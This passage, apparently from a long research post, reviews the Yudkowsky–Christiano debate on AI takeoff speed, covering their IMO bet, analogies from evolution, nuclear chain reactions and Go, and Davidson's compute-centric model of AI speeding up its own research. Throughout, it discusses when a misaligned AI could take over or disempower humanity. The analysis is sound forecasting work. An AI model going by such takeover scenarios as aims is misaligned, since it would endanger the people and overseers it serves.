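Yudkowsky replied that Christiano could publish his own forecast for the next five years without an opponent and earn a reputation from it, as Dario Amodei had done by predicting the success of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Christiano answered that his predictions all felt boring. He said that if he expected strange events to be rare and Yudkowsky expected them all the time, his own probabilities would show little without Yudkowsky's for comparison. He wanted a batch of questions on which Yudkowsky said 20% and he said 5%.

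On the first night, Yudkowsky and Christiano came closest to finding a bet when they discussed Codex. Yudkowsky said he might take a bet in which Christiano named a path for the technology and he took "literally anything else but that". But neither would have been surprised if Codex had stagnated for five years, so they considered betting only on whether its income rose smoothly or in jumps. Both then saw ways this would be unfair to Yudkowsky. Christiano pointed out that programmers might be slow to adopt a greatly improved product, which would make a sudden technical advance look gradual. Yudkowsky added that competition might hold down the companies' earnings no matter how much the product was worth to users.

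Yudkowsky and Christiano had more trouble agreeing on what to measure. In the comments, Matthew Barnett showed that GPT-3 had been only a year or two ahead of the trend on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The writer Gwern replied that nobody cared about perplexity for its own sake. GPT-3 had mattered because of what it could suddenly do, Gwern said, and the trend line had not helped anyone predict that. Yudkowsky said this was part of why he found it hard to bet with Christiano, since he did not care about the quantities that changed smoothly. Christiano said he was happy to forecast dollars, jobs or any existing benchmark, and that Yudkowsky should name something else if these were the wrong things to measure.

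Gwern's objection is good because a smooth curve is not very reassuring if nobody knows which point on it brings a dangerous ability. But the objection does not help settle a bet, because nobody had written down beforehand which abilities were important.

Some forecasts were precise but tested only one man's views. Christiano predicted that the chip designer Nvidia would lose its large markup and fall behind other companies exposed to AI. He disagreed with the stock market about this, but Yudkowsky had no view, so the forecast had no bearing on the two men's argument.

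Each also misjudged what the other would predict. In 2022 Yudkowsky listed things he thought were more likely if Christiano's view was right than if his own was, including good programmers earning $10 million a year and a $10 trillion budget for training a single AI model. Christiano did not expect many programmers to earn that much, and he thought nobody would spend $10 trillion on one model until after humanity had faced the danger from misaligned AI.

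### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky found a disagreement they could check when they discussed proving theorems. Mathematicians and AI researchers had proposed a "grand challenge" to build an AI that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Christiano at first said this was significantly more than five years away, and put the chance of success in 2024 at about 1%. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised at all if it happened that year. The forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was about 8% by 2025, and Yudkowsky doubled that.

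Christiano then looked at past problems and medal thresholds and raised his estimate. He recorded that by February 2022 he gave an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16%, that an AI built before the contest would reach gold under the contestants' time limits in some year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he defined in advance as usually number six. Yudkowsky gave no figure for that, but he dropped the grand challenge's requirement that the developers publish their system, because it concerned their behaviour rather than the AI's abilities.

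At the contest in July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google each scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), traders on prediction markets had thought gold unlikely that year. The president of the IMO confirmed Google's score, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its answers. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, noted that the two systems had solved the same five problems and missed the sixth. So Yudkowsky won on the gold medal, and the event Christiano had given a 4% chance did not happen. Manifold, a prediction market site, settled its question about the bet on 9 December. A commenter under Christiano's original post reports that the answer was yes and that Christiano confirmed it.

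Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so a reader who trusted them equally beforehand should, on this evidence alone, trust Yudkowsky's forecasting twice as much. Christiano called this one bit of credit. Had no AI won gold, the ratio would have been 92% to 84%, and Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit. A commenter thought a factor of two was far too strong for a question on which neither man had spent much effort, and suggested 1.05. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to move much. In the 2021 comments, he had calculated that a proper test might use eight bets at 4% against 12%. He would double his standing if none of the events happened, and Yudkowsky would gain a factor of about 1.5 if one did. They ended up making only one bet, and their odds on it were closer together than in that example.

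Christiano had also said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. The hard takeoff estimate would rise because progress would then seem to depend more on how hard people worked on a problem, and less on slow, smooth improvement as models grew. He added that he would update somewhat less if the AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, as both systems did. By his own rule, his probability of a hard takeoff should have ended up between 30% and 50%.

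That change is not trivial, but it is weak evidence about whether transformation or takeover comes first. Christiano gave several reasons when he recorded the bet. Proving theorems had attracted little investment, so a leap there would not show whether progress is smooth in crowded fields. There was almost no past trend to extrapolate from. The work also had little economic value, so the result could not show whether people would invest heavily in useful AI first. Before the 2025 contest, he wrote on Manifold that he had revised his early estimates within a week without seeing any new AI, which suggested that he had mainly misjudged how hard Olympiad problems are. Still, public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations.

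The medals may not have marked a large advance that summer. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any problem AI had solved.

The contest result is relevant to the order of events mainly as evidence of how fast AI is improving. If AI gains abilities sooner than forecasters expect but businesses adopt them no faster, there will be fewer years for growth to rise before a dangerous system exists. A single contest result can change estimates of that period only slightly.

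### What each man said would count against him

Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's prediction would change if "all hell breaks loose" in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano said he would have been wrong if this meant a Dyson sphere, a vast structure built around the sun to collect its energy, but not if it meant only that things felt crazy. Yudkowsky then asked about a case in between, in which the AI field felt crazy in 2025 and the end came less than four years later. Christiano replied that some of his important assumptions would have failed by then and that he would not trust the forecast much. The world did not end in 2025, but this is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view because he had picked the year as an example, and the case in between could still happen before 2029 is over.

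Christiano named other developments that would count against his view. He would be wrong if human gatekeepers limited AI research so tightly that AI could never double the field's overall pace. He also thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or could not, and then one day changed their minds. He would move towards Yudkowsky's view if the world went from having spent $100 billion on AI research in total to spending $1 trillion in a single year, because someone could then pull far ahead before competitors had tried the same approach.

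Yudkowsky committed himself to less. Besides the concession on 10% growth, his firmest statement was that AI investment and revenue in the trillions sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Just over an hour later he weakened this, writing that a trillion dollars might go into what looked like AI research and the system that ended the world could still be a strange prototype from outside the main line of work. The next day he added that he could even imagine the dangerous system coming from the research that attracted the money, though he thought this less likely and still expected everybody to die.

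The first statement is the better test of his picture of the years beforehand, because under the later ones almost nothing could count against that picture in time. The $250 billion of US AI output in 2025 does not yet count against it, because both men had allowed for revenues of that size.

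## Testing the claim that weaker systems come first

The two views predict similar events for years, so readers have to judge them largely by their arguments. The main argument that transformation will come first is from Christiano's 2018 essay and has four steps.

1. Before anybody builds a takeover-capable system, somebody will build a slightly weaker one.
2. The weaker system will be able to change the world nearly as much.
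3. People will build it and use it as soon as they can, because it pays.
4. So weaker systems will already have changed the world when the first takeover-capable system arrives.

Christiano wrote about "incredibly intelligent" AI rather than AI capable of taking over, so this version of the claim assumes that both arrive at about the same time. If a much less intelligent system could take over, the one just before it might not be intelligent enough to change science or the economy much.

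### How much earlier the weaker system comes

Yudkowsky accepts that a weaker system will come first, but he thinks this proves very little. In December 1942, physicists at the University of Chicago started the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite. He points out in Yudkowsky and Christiano that a pile just short of sustaining a chain reaction existed "one hour earlier". If AI developed that quickly, nobody would have time to use the weaker system. Christiano's argument requires the weaker system to come years earlier, and Yudkowsky complains that Christiano's essay assumes this gap without arguing for it.

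Christiano bases his estimate of years on how fast AI is improving now. He suggests asking how long a given AI system would take to improve itself explosively without human help. He expects that time to fall steadily, perhaps halving each year. At that rate, a system that needed two hours would arrive about thirteen years after one that needed two years, and the slower system's explosion would be long over by then.

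Yudkowsky thinks a weak system would never improve itself explosively. He doubts that GPT-3 would, however long it ran, and Christiano agrees about GPT-3. Ajeya Cotra, who joined a later round of the debate, suggested that they disagree about how long the first systems capable of it would take. Yudkowsky expects them to need only a short time, while Christiano expects a long time that then shrinks year by year. He thought this was probably their main disagreement.

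### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky mainly disputes the claim that the weaker system would have nearly as much effect. He thinks technology does not usually translate smoothly into ability, or ability into impact.

His most important example is human evolution. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the machinery of a human brain, but they have had far less than 10% of our effect on the planet. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase changed little, but the second led to mathematics, guns and spaceships. Alexander also compares the timescales: seven million years is about the same share of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared as one year is of AI research since 1955. He calls the comparison very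 forced, but on that scale a chimpanzee-level AI would have only a year to transform the economy.

Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and breeding as chimpanzees, which depends very little on doing science or passing on technology. Simple changes might therefore have made them far better at both, but there was little selection pressure for those changes. Alexander compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. Its sales leap when it finally sets one up, but only because it had overlooked something obvious. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems, so they will probably make any easy improvement as soon as they find it.

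Yudkowsky answers that this misses the main lesson. He argues that a fairly small number of genetic changes turned a brain suited to a chimpanzee's problems into one that could handle nuclear physics, so such changes are possible and AI developers might come across something similar. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* agrees that simple changes must have existed, and says the open question is whether people would miss their equivalents in AI.

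If people find them early, the first general AI should be a poor one. Christiano argues that designers will accept slower or more expensive systems to get generality as soon as it helps. Yudkowsky finds this very plausible, but he sees two differences from early humans. The first general AI might already write code, do exact arithmetic and think much faster than we do. Its owners could also give it a hundred times more computing power once they saw an exciting result, whereas evolution took millions of years to enlarge brains.

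The two men also disagree about whether humans needed a new brain design. Christiano thinks humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in having a larger brain with more neurons, plus modest adjustments like those earlier primates had undergone. Yudkowsky objects that elephants have brains three or four times as heavy as ours, so size alone cannot explain the difference. Christiano replies that elephants need large brains to run large bodies and probably have far fewer synapses, the connections between neurons. If Christiano is right, the human case shows that steady growth can have a sudden effect, which still helps Yudkowsky's case.

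Alexander concluded that the example should not carry much weight. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a post criticising Christiano's reply, ended with only a small shift towards expecting a very fast takeoff. That seems about right. The example proves that a small change can enormously increase ability, but it is a poor guide to how often such changes will surprise developers, because evolution was not selecting for them.

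### Aircraft, bombs, Go and Bitcoin

Yudkowsky's other examples come from human technology, where people were trying to make something useful. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their 1903 Flyer, but these were not powered aircraft that flew 80% slower. In a discussion with Yudkowsky and Christiano, Cotra answered on Christiano's behalf that it matters what one measures. Few people had been trying to fly higher, but many wanted cheaper travel, and the Flyer did not lower the cost per mile. Aircraft changed travel only after decades of further work. In her version of Christiano's view, AI has already had its equivalent of the Flyer, for instance AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and today's systems correspond to later aircraft.

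Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, objected that what a first version can do depends on the physics of the particular technology, since the first aeroplane was feeble but the first atomic bomb destroyed a city. The bomb is Yudkowsky's best example because it came less than three years after the first nuclear reactor. Christiano agreed that it was close to the limit of what he found plausible for AI. He pointed out that it took years and tens of billions of dollars to develop, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending. He also thought it needed a few more years and tens of billions more before it caused much more destruction per dollar than ordinary weapons.

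The bomb was therefore expensive, and it did not come as a surprise from an obscure workshop. But it is an uncomfortable precedent for anyone who expects AI to transform science and the economy before any system could take over. Nuclear weapons could destroy cities long before nuclear physics had any noticeable effect on economic growth. The first nuclear power station to supply a public grid opened in 1954, nine years after Hiroshima.

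Christiano offered numbers for one case, Go. Players measure differences in strength in stones, meaning the extra stones a weaker player receives at the start. He estimated that Go programs improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. By his estimate, the first AlphaGo was four or five stones better than the best programs of four years earlier, which is close to the trend, and one of those stones came from using more computing power during play. But DeepMind's later versions gained about eight more stones very quickly. He first estimated that DeepMind was five or six years ahead of the trend, then raised this to about ten.

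Yudkowsky thought that going from strong amateur to top professional in four years was an enormous leap. He suspected that it looked normal only in hindsight, because someone could always find a unit afterwards that made it look that way. Forecasts from the time partly support each man. In 2014 Bostrom wrote that Go programs might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at the same rate. AlphaGo did it in 2016. Yudkowsky remembered forecasters giving it a 20% chance against the champion Lee Sedol, but commenters found that two forecasting sites had put it at about 65% just before the match, when AlphaGo had already beaten the European champion.

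Christiano attributed the jump in Go ability to a large laboratory taking up the problem, after individual programmers had written most of the earlier programs. He expects jumps where people have spent little, and much smoother progress where they have spent a lot. Go fits that rule, but it also shows that ability can jump by about ten years' worth of progress without a noticeable effect on the economy.

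Yudkowsky says that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas was handling 10% as many transactions. But a currency is worth having largely because other people accept it, so a rival's small share is weak evidence of how good its technology was. Bitcoin launched in 2009 and took twelve years to reach a total value of a trillion dollars. Christiano added that Bitcoin was small even compared with the AI of 2021.

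These cases refute any rule that 95% of a technology must bring at least 10% of its impact. They are much weaker evidence that impact arrives without warning, since aircraft and Bitcoin both spent years as curiosities and only the atomic bomb, a weapon, did not.

### The arithmetic of a chain reaction

Yudkowsky also uses nuclear physics to argue that a smooth change in design can turn a process that dies out into one that explodes. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, it releases more neutrons, and some of these split further nuclei. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons in each generation per neutron in the previous one. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he says there is a huge gap in behaviour between a *k* of 0.999 and a *k* of 1.001. He thinks AI that improves AI will have a similar threshold.

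A neutron population changes by a factor of *k*ⁿ over *n* generations. Over 10,000 generations, a *k* of 1.001 multiplies the population by about 22,000, while a *k* of 0.999 leaves about 0.00005 of the original number. A 0.2% difference in *k* therefore changes the result by a factor of nearly 500 million.

This calculation leaves out new neutrons from outside. Suppose a steady source adds one neutron per generation, much as human researchers would keep contributing ideas while AI did part of the work. The total is then 1 + *k* + *k*² + …. If *k* is below the threshold of 1, the total settles at 1/(1 − *k*), which is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. The table gives the number of neutrons present after different numbers of generations, starting from none.

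| Multiplication factor | 100 generations | 1,000 generations | 10,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 63 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 95 | 632 | 1,000 |
| 1.001 | 105 | 1,717 | 22 million |

Yudkowsky is right that crossing the threshold changes how a pile behaves, since only a pile above it grows without limit. But with a steady source, Christiano's weaker system exists and has a large effect. A pile that approaches the threshold slowly multiplies its source by ten, then a hundred, then a thousand before it can run away. Crossing the threshold also has a modest effect at first. After 1,000 generations, the pile at 1.001 has less than three times as many neutrons as the pile at 0.999.

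The warning this gives depends on the length of a generation and the size of the steps in *k*. At *k* = 1.001, the number of neutrons in a chain doubles in about 693 generations, which is four weeks if a generation lasts an hour and 58 years if it lasts a month. If one new model took *k* from 0.5 to 1.1, there would be almost no warning, because a pile at 0.5 only doubles the neutrons from its source, while one at 1.1 doubles its output every seven or eight generations. Gradual improvement therefore need not have gradual effects, but we would have to measure how strongly AI speeds up AI research to know whether AI will cross a threshold in one step.

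### Whether money finds the weaker system first

Christiano's argument also requires people to build the weaker system in time, and he argues that profit would motivate them to. If someone can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile to raise half as much for an AI that would only transform it. That investor would earn absurd profits for six months.

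Yudkowsky thinks this assumes investors know far more than they do. He borrows the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", something that people could find out but that few yet believe. If the route to powerful AI is a secret, one company might spend $1 billion on it before anyone else has spent $100 million. He says that if every profitable opportunity were funded on time, vaccine factories would have been ready when Covid-19 appeared. He also claims to have read about the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property company, weeks before they shook the markets. He says that when DeepMind built AlphaGo, no other team of about 15 people with a large company's chips was trying to build anything like it.

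Christiano's argument requires many well-funded investors, but they need not be perfect. That condition looks easier to meet than it did in 2021, because AI is no longer as neglected as computer Go was. But even with heavy spending on today's methods, a neglected method could still work better.

Yudkowsky also doubts that the investor's half-price system could exist, because it would have to be powerful enough to transform the world quickly despite regulators and bureaucrats, yet too weak to endanger it. He thinks any AI that could force through so much change would already be capable of explosive self-improvement if its developers failed to align it. Careful owners would therefore hold it back, and the world would end if a careless one didn't. Christiano expects AI to do a great deal through speed and low cost well before it reaches that level. If he is wrong, more investment would bring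 the danger forward without lengthening the gap between transformative AI and dangerous AI.

Even if Christiano's example works exactly as he describes, it gives a lead of six months. That is long enough to make profits and perhaps to speed up AI research markedly, but far too short for world output to double over four years.

### What the record of past technologies shows

Instead of trading examples, one can count sudden jumps across many technologies, as AI Impacts did in its study of discontinuities in such things as ship size, bridge length and explosive power. Christiano and colleagues spent much of their later discussion on whether the results are relevant to AI. Cotra described the study as measuring how often a clever innovation brings a large improvement to a technology that is already receiving a lot of resources. The researcher Carl Shulman read the results as showing that this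 happens very rarely, including in computer science. When thousands or millions of people contribute, their small advances average out into a fairly smooth trend.

Shulman expects wild acceleration near the end, as AI increasingly improves its own hardware and software. But he doubts that a huge leap in algorithms will coincide with this. He calls such a leap a "separate, additional miracle" and thinks it deserves a large penalty in probability.

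Bensinger asked why bridges should tell us anything about whether an efficient algorithm for scientific reasoning exists. He said he would learn much more from how clever humans turned out to be, or from how much GPT-3 could do. Yudkowsky imagined somebody at the dawn of humanity comparing how high different species could fly to judge how surprising it would be for one of them to leave the atmosphere. These are good objections to using the study to forecast what AI will eventually do, but Cotra had not used it that way. The study is evidence about how people make progress when they try hard, and bridges are relevant to that. It makes a sudden leap less likely, but not very unlikely, because AI could still be one of the exceptions.

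Christiano thought that in a few years it would be very surprising if a single innovation improved AI more than spending four times as much on computing power. Larger gains had happened before. The transformer, the 2017 design behind most modern language models, matched the translation quality of earlier designs with roughly 100 times less computing power for English to German, and 10 times less for English to French. Yudkowsky expected more gains of that size, and Christiano did not. But Christiano also estimated that the older designs, with continuing small fixes, were only about three times less efficient than the transformer at predicting text. Whether the transformer counts as a break in the trend or a modest improvement therefore depends on the task.

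### A steady index and a sudden score

The AI results of 2026 show the same thing on a larger scale. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. In *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Epoch gave OpenAI's new flagship 167 points, compared with 150 for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 a year that Epoch finds for the best models since September 2024. The trend steepened once, in 2024, but has been fairly straight since.

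Scores rose abruptly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them, but the best AI score was 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra was close to the trend on Epoch's index, but its ARC-AGI-3 score was far above any AI's score six months earlier. On the same day, it scored 99.9% when run inside software with memory features designed by OpenAI, so part of the result depends on the software around the model.

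Steady progress can produce such a leap. If every task in a test takes ten steps and one mistake ruins the task, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time completes 0.6% of the tasks (0.6¹⁰). At 80% per step it completes 11%, and at 95% it completes 60%. The score rises a hundredfold while the reliability of each step rises by only a little more than half. ARC-AGI-3 may not work this way, but the calculation shows why a sudden rise in a score is weak evidence of a sudden rise in ability.

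A leap in a benchmark score is even weaker evidence of a sudden rise in impact. People choose benchmark tasks because they are easy to mark, whereas a business needs the whole job done, including the parts that the test omits. AlphaGo and the 2025 Olympiad medals were striking results in fields where almost nobody wanted to buy the output. Christiano can fairly dismiss ARC-AGI-3 on these grounds until somebody shows that the same leap has occurred in work that people pay for.

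The index's steady rise is not strong evidence that weaker systems will come first, either. A point on the index doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of research or money, so a constant number of points a year might bring small gains for a decade and then very large ones. The ten-step calculation also applies to dangerous abilities. If a takeover needed a hundred steps to go right, an AI with 95% reliability per step would succeed 0.6% of the time, and one with 99.5% reliability would succeed 61% of the time. The ability to take over could then appear abruptly while every general measure stayed on trend. Long research projects could become possible just as abruptly if they needed as many steps and were equally intolerant of mistakes. In practice, researchers can usually notice a mistake and try again, which should make useful work possible earlier than a takeover that allows only one attempt.

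### Gradual progress followed by a jump

Some researchers think Christiano is right about the years before a certain point and Yudkowsky is right about what happens after it. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, believes today's AI lacks several important properties of human thought. She thinks supplying them will take new kinds of algorithm, so she expects progress to come partly in spurts and powerful AI to arrive later than either man does.

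Kosoy starts from Christiano's model of growth. In its simplest version, the rate of progress equals the square of AI's current capability (d*x*/d*t* = *x*²). The resulting curve, a hyperbola, is smooth but reaches infinity at a definite date. Christiano had also argued that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, so progress doesn't jump when the new one catches up. Kosoy accepts both points and imagines two hyperbolas, one for AI that helps human researchers in ordinary ways and one for AI designed to be as good as possible at improving itself. Actual progress follows whichever curve is higher.

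Suppose the ordinary curve would reach infinity in year 20. The new approach responds ten times as strongly to its own progress and catches up in year 10. In year 5 it was still only a quarter as good as the old one, so it would have attracted little notice. From year 10, ability grows ten times as fast, without a jump in its level. The next doubling takes six months instead of five years, and the curve reaches infinity in year 11, nine years earlier than someone extrapolating the old trend would have expected.

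A commenter on Kosoy's argument reached a similar view by different reasoning. He expected AI to improve gradually until it could do research on its own, because gains from larger models follow regular patterns and the supply of hardware and money changes slowly. After that, he thought a jump to superintelligence would be possible within months, because AI researchers would think so much faster than human ones. He argued that because gradual progress and a jump would have different causes, we can infer very little from the first about whether the second will happen. He thought the gradual period could end early if somebody learned how to generate much better training data.

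This position fits the evidence better than either extreme. It explains why AI Impacts and Epoch find mostly steady trends, and does not require the human case to be a fluke. It also limits what Christiano's argument can establish. Weaker systems would come first and people would use them, but how much those systems changed science and the economy would depend on how useful AI becomes before it can do research unaided. If such systems can double the pace of AI research, a transformation by that measure would come before takeover, but perhaps by only a few months, and world output would probably still be close to its old trend.

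## Estimating how quickly AI research speeds itself up

If AI doubles the pace of AI research before any system can take over, the time between the two depends on how fast research moves after the doubling. In disagreement 4 of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano writes that AI will most likely improve itself by doing research and development the way humans do. He doesn't think being "smart enough to improve itself" is a crucial threshold, because AI systems will get better at this gradually. He reads Yudkowsky as expecting extremely fast self-improvement before the same systems can make superhuman contributions to other fields, and calls this mostly unjustified. In disagreement 7 he adds that well before AI can double the pace of AI research, it will contribute in small ways by generating ideas, noticing problems with them and proposing changes.

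*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes recursive improvement similarly, as something that people, AI agents, automated tests and computers can do together without any program rewriting its own code. Improvement is recursive only if each round increases the capacity to make the next, so greater use of AI in research isn't enough to show that it is happening.

Even if no single ability is decisive, there may still be a threshold in how strongly AI research speeds itself up, as there is in a nuclear chain reaction.

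### Christiano's series of doublings

Christiano expected human researchers alone to double the efficiency of AI about once a year. His later doublings take six and three months, and if each doubling continues to take half as long as the one before, the total is 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … months. The sum of such a series is its first term divided by one minus the ratio between terms, which gives 12/(1 − ½) = 24 months. All the doublings, however many there are, would therefore fit within 24 months of the start.

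If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, all the remaining doublings together take only as long as the one that just finished. Someone who waits for the six-month doubling to finish before believing in the acceleration would have six months left before all the remaining doublings are complete.

The series cannot continue indefinitely. After four doublings, 22.5 months have passed and AI is 16 times as efficient, so the fifth doubling would have to take about three weeks, but a large training run can take months. The series is therefore a guide only to the early doublings, and even those will halve in length only if improvements do not get much harder to find.

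### Returns to research

Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling the efficiency of its software lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If the next doubling takes the same amount of work as the last, twice the workforce finishes it in half the time, as in Christiano's series. If it takes twice the work, it takes just as long as the last. If it takes more than twice the work, each doubling takes longer than the last.

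The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient.

| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Years for ten doublings | Years for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 times | 75% | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 1.74 times | 87% | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| 2 times | 100% | 10 | No limit |
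| 2.5 times | 125% | 33 | No limit |

Economists write the same idea as d*A*/d*t* = *R*^λ × *A*^(1−β), where *A* is the efficiency of the software and *R* is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find. When AI does the research, *R* grows in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). That rate rises as *A* grows if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, which gives exponential growth, and falls if λ is smaller.

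The figure of 1.74 in the table comes from an estimate for real software in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023). Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on AI software research had produced roughly 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency therefore multiplies the total work by 2^(1/1.25), or 1.74, so the next one takes 1.74 times as much work as the last. On this estimate, the feedback is just strong enough for progress to accelerate. Each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before, and the whole series lasts almost eight years instead of two. Christiano's halving would need a lot of help from better chips and more money, both of which he expected, unless successive doublings got no harder.

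Davidson calls his data on software spending shaky, and most industries have had worse returns to research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more researchers. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can still speed up in calendar time, even as each improvement takes more work, if enough contributors work in parallel and share their results. AI could supply those contributors much faster than universities can.

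### Davidson's model

Davidson defines takeoff as the period in which AI goes from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating 100%, and he thinks AI could very likely disempower humanity permanently by the end of it. He estimates how long takeoff lasts by dividing the distance between those two levels by the speed at which AI crosses it.

The distance is measured in effective compute, the computing power used to train a system multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. Davidson's best guess was that the system able to do everything needs 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) more than the one able to do 20%, though he considered anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and he guessed that two more steps of that size might cover the distance, which suggests about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of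 human brains suggest a smaller figure. If a 10% larger brain adds five IQ points, one ten times larger adds about 120, and training a model ten times larger takes perhaps 100 times as much computing power. None of this evidence is strong, and the distance is one of the inputs that affect the result most.

Effective compute grows when developers spend more on training, when chips get cheaper and when algorithms improve. Davidson first estimated how fast people would increase it without help from AI. Developers could gain about one order of magnitude by using a larger share of the world's chips for one training run, then about 0.4 a year from everything else. At that rate, gaining four orders of magnitude would take about eight years. A more careful simulation of human investment gave twelve years.

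Davidson then let AI do part of the research. If AI automates a share *x* of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − *x*). Output can rise further if plentiful AI work on some tasks partly makes up for scarce human work on others. Davidson's best guess is that the maximum is the cube of 1/(1 − *x*), so automating half the tasks multiplies research output by two to eight. Including this feedback shortened the twelve years to five.

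Finally, he ran 10,000 simulations with different inputs. The median fell to about three years, partly because the typical distance was 3.3 orders of magnitude instead of four, and partly because AI research may be easier to automate than other work. He then adjusted the results by judgement to allow for sudden leaps in AI ability and delays in using new systems. The table gives the years from 20% to 100% automation.

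| Estimate | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations, whole economy | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Simulations, AI software and hardware research | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| Davidson's own view, whole economy | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |
| Davidson's own view, AI software and hardware research | 1 | 5 | 25 |

The periods given for AI research are longer because they start earlier. By the time AI can do 20% of the work in the whole economy, it may already do most of the work in AI research.

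The slide summary *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* gives a distance of 3.5 orders of magnitude and a speed of 1.3 orders of magnitude a year, of which better algorithms contribute 0.8. Dividing distance by speed gives 2.7 years, which agrees with the report. The slides also give a range of half a year to 16 years, calculated by dividing a small distance by a high speed (1 ÷ 2) and a large distance by a low speed (8 ÷ 0.5). This range is not a probability interval.

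Some of the 2023 inputs now look too slow. Davidson assumed that algorithms for training general AI would double in efficiency every 2.5 years. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of about threefold improvement a year for the main stage of training, and one estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process. They also cite growth of four to five times a year in the computing power used for training. Multiplying threefold better algorithms by 4.5 times the computing power gives 13.5 times as much effective compute each year, or about 1.1 orders of magnitude. At that rate, developers would cross Davidson's four orders of magnitude in about three and a half years, even if AI did not speed up research at all. This assumes that spending on chips keeps growing this fast, which shortages of power or capital could prevent. Data on training runs since 2024 are also scarce.

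### What later models added

Davidson's model allows scarce tasks to slow research, but later work gives more weight to possible bottlenecks. In 2025, he and Daniel Eth wrote a report for the research group Forethought on whether automated research could cause an explosion in software alone. Cunningham and colleagues cite the report as evidence that past returns to AI research would not be enough for self-sustaining acceleration without AI's own contribution. In April 2026, Davidson, Basil Halperin and others added economic feedback loops, in which better AI earns money that buys more chips and data. Several loops together can sustain an acceleration that none could alone, although the economic ones work more slowly.

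One possible bottleneck is the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Philip Trammell argues that limits on parallel work could delay a technological singularity even after AI has automated research. Such limits lower λ in the equation above. Suppose that doubling the workforce makes research only 41% faster, and that past returns are still 1.25. Each doubling then takes 93% as long as the last, so the series still accelerates, but it lasts about 15 years instead of eight.

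Progress also depends on computing power for experiments. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. If every new idea needs a large experiment, a million extra AI researchers would mostly wait for chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for such experiments, but their results were inconclusive. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because whether progress accelerates or stalls could depend on the answer.

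Better algorithms may also be useful only in larger training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms have improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. In the extreme case, even a much better algorithm would bring no benefit until a company had built enough data centres to use it.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow ability from broad ability. AI might become extremely good at making measurable parts of training cheaper while improving slowly at work whose results are hard to check. They expect such progress to come in spurts. If training consists of two processes that cost the same, making one free only doubles overall efficiency, and further progress depends on the other. If a takeover needs broad ability, a narrow acceleration would lengthen the gap between AI transforming science and the economy and any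 system being able to take over. But the skills that improve fastest would include programming, which is useful for attacking computer systems.

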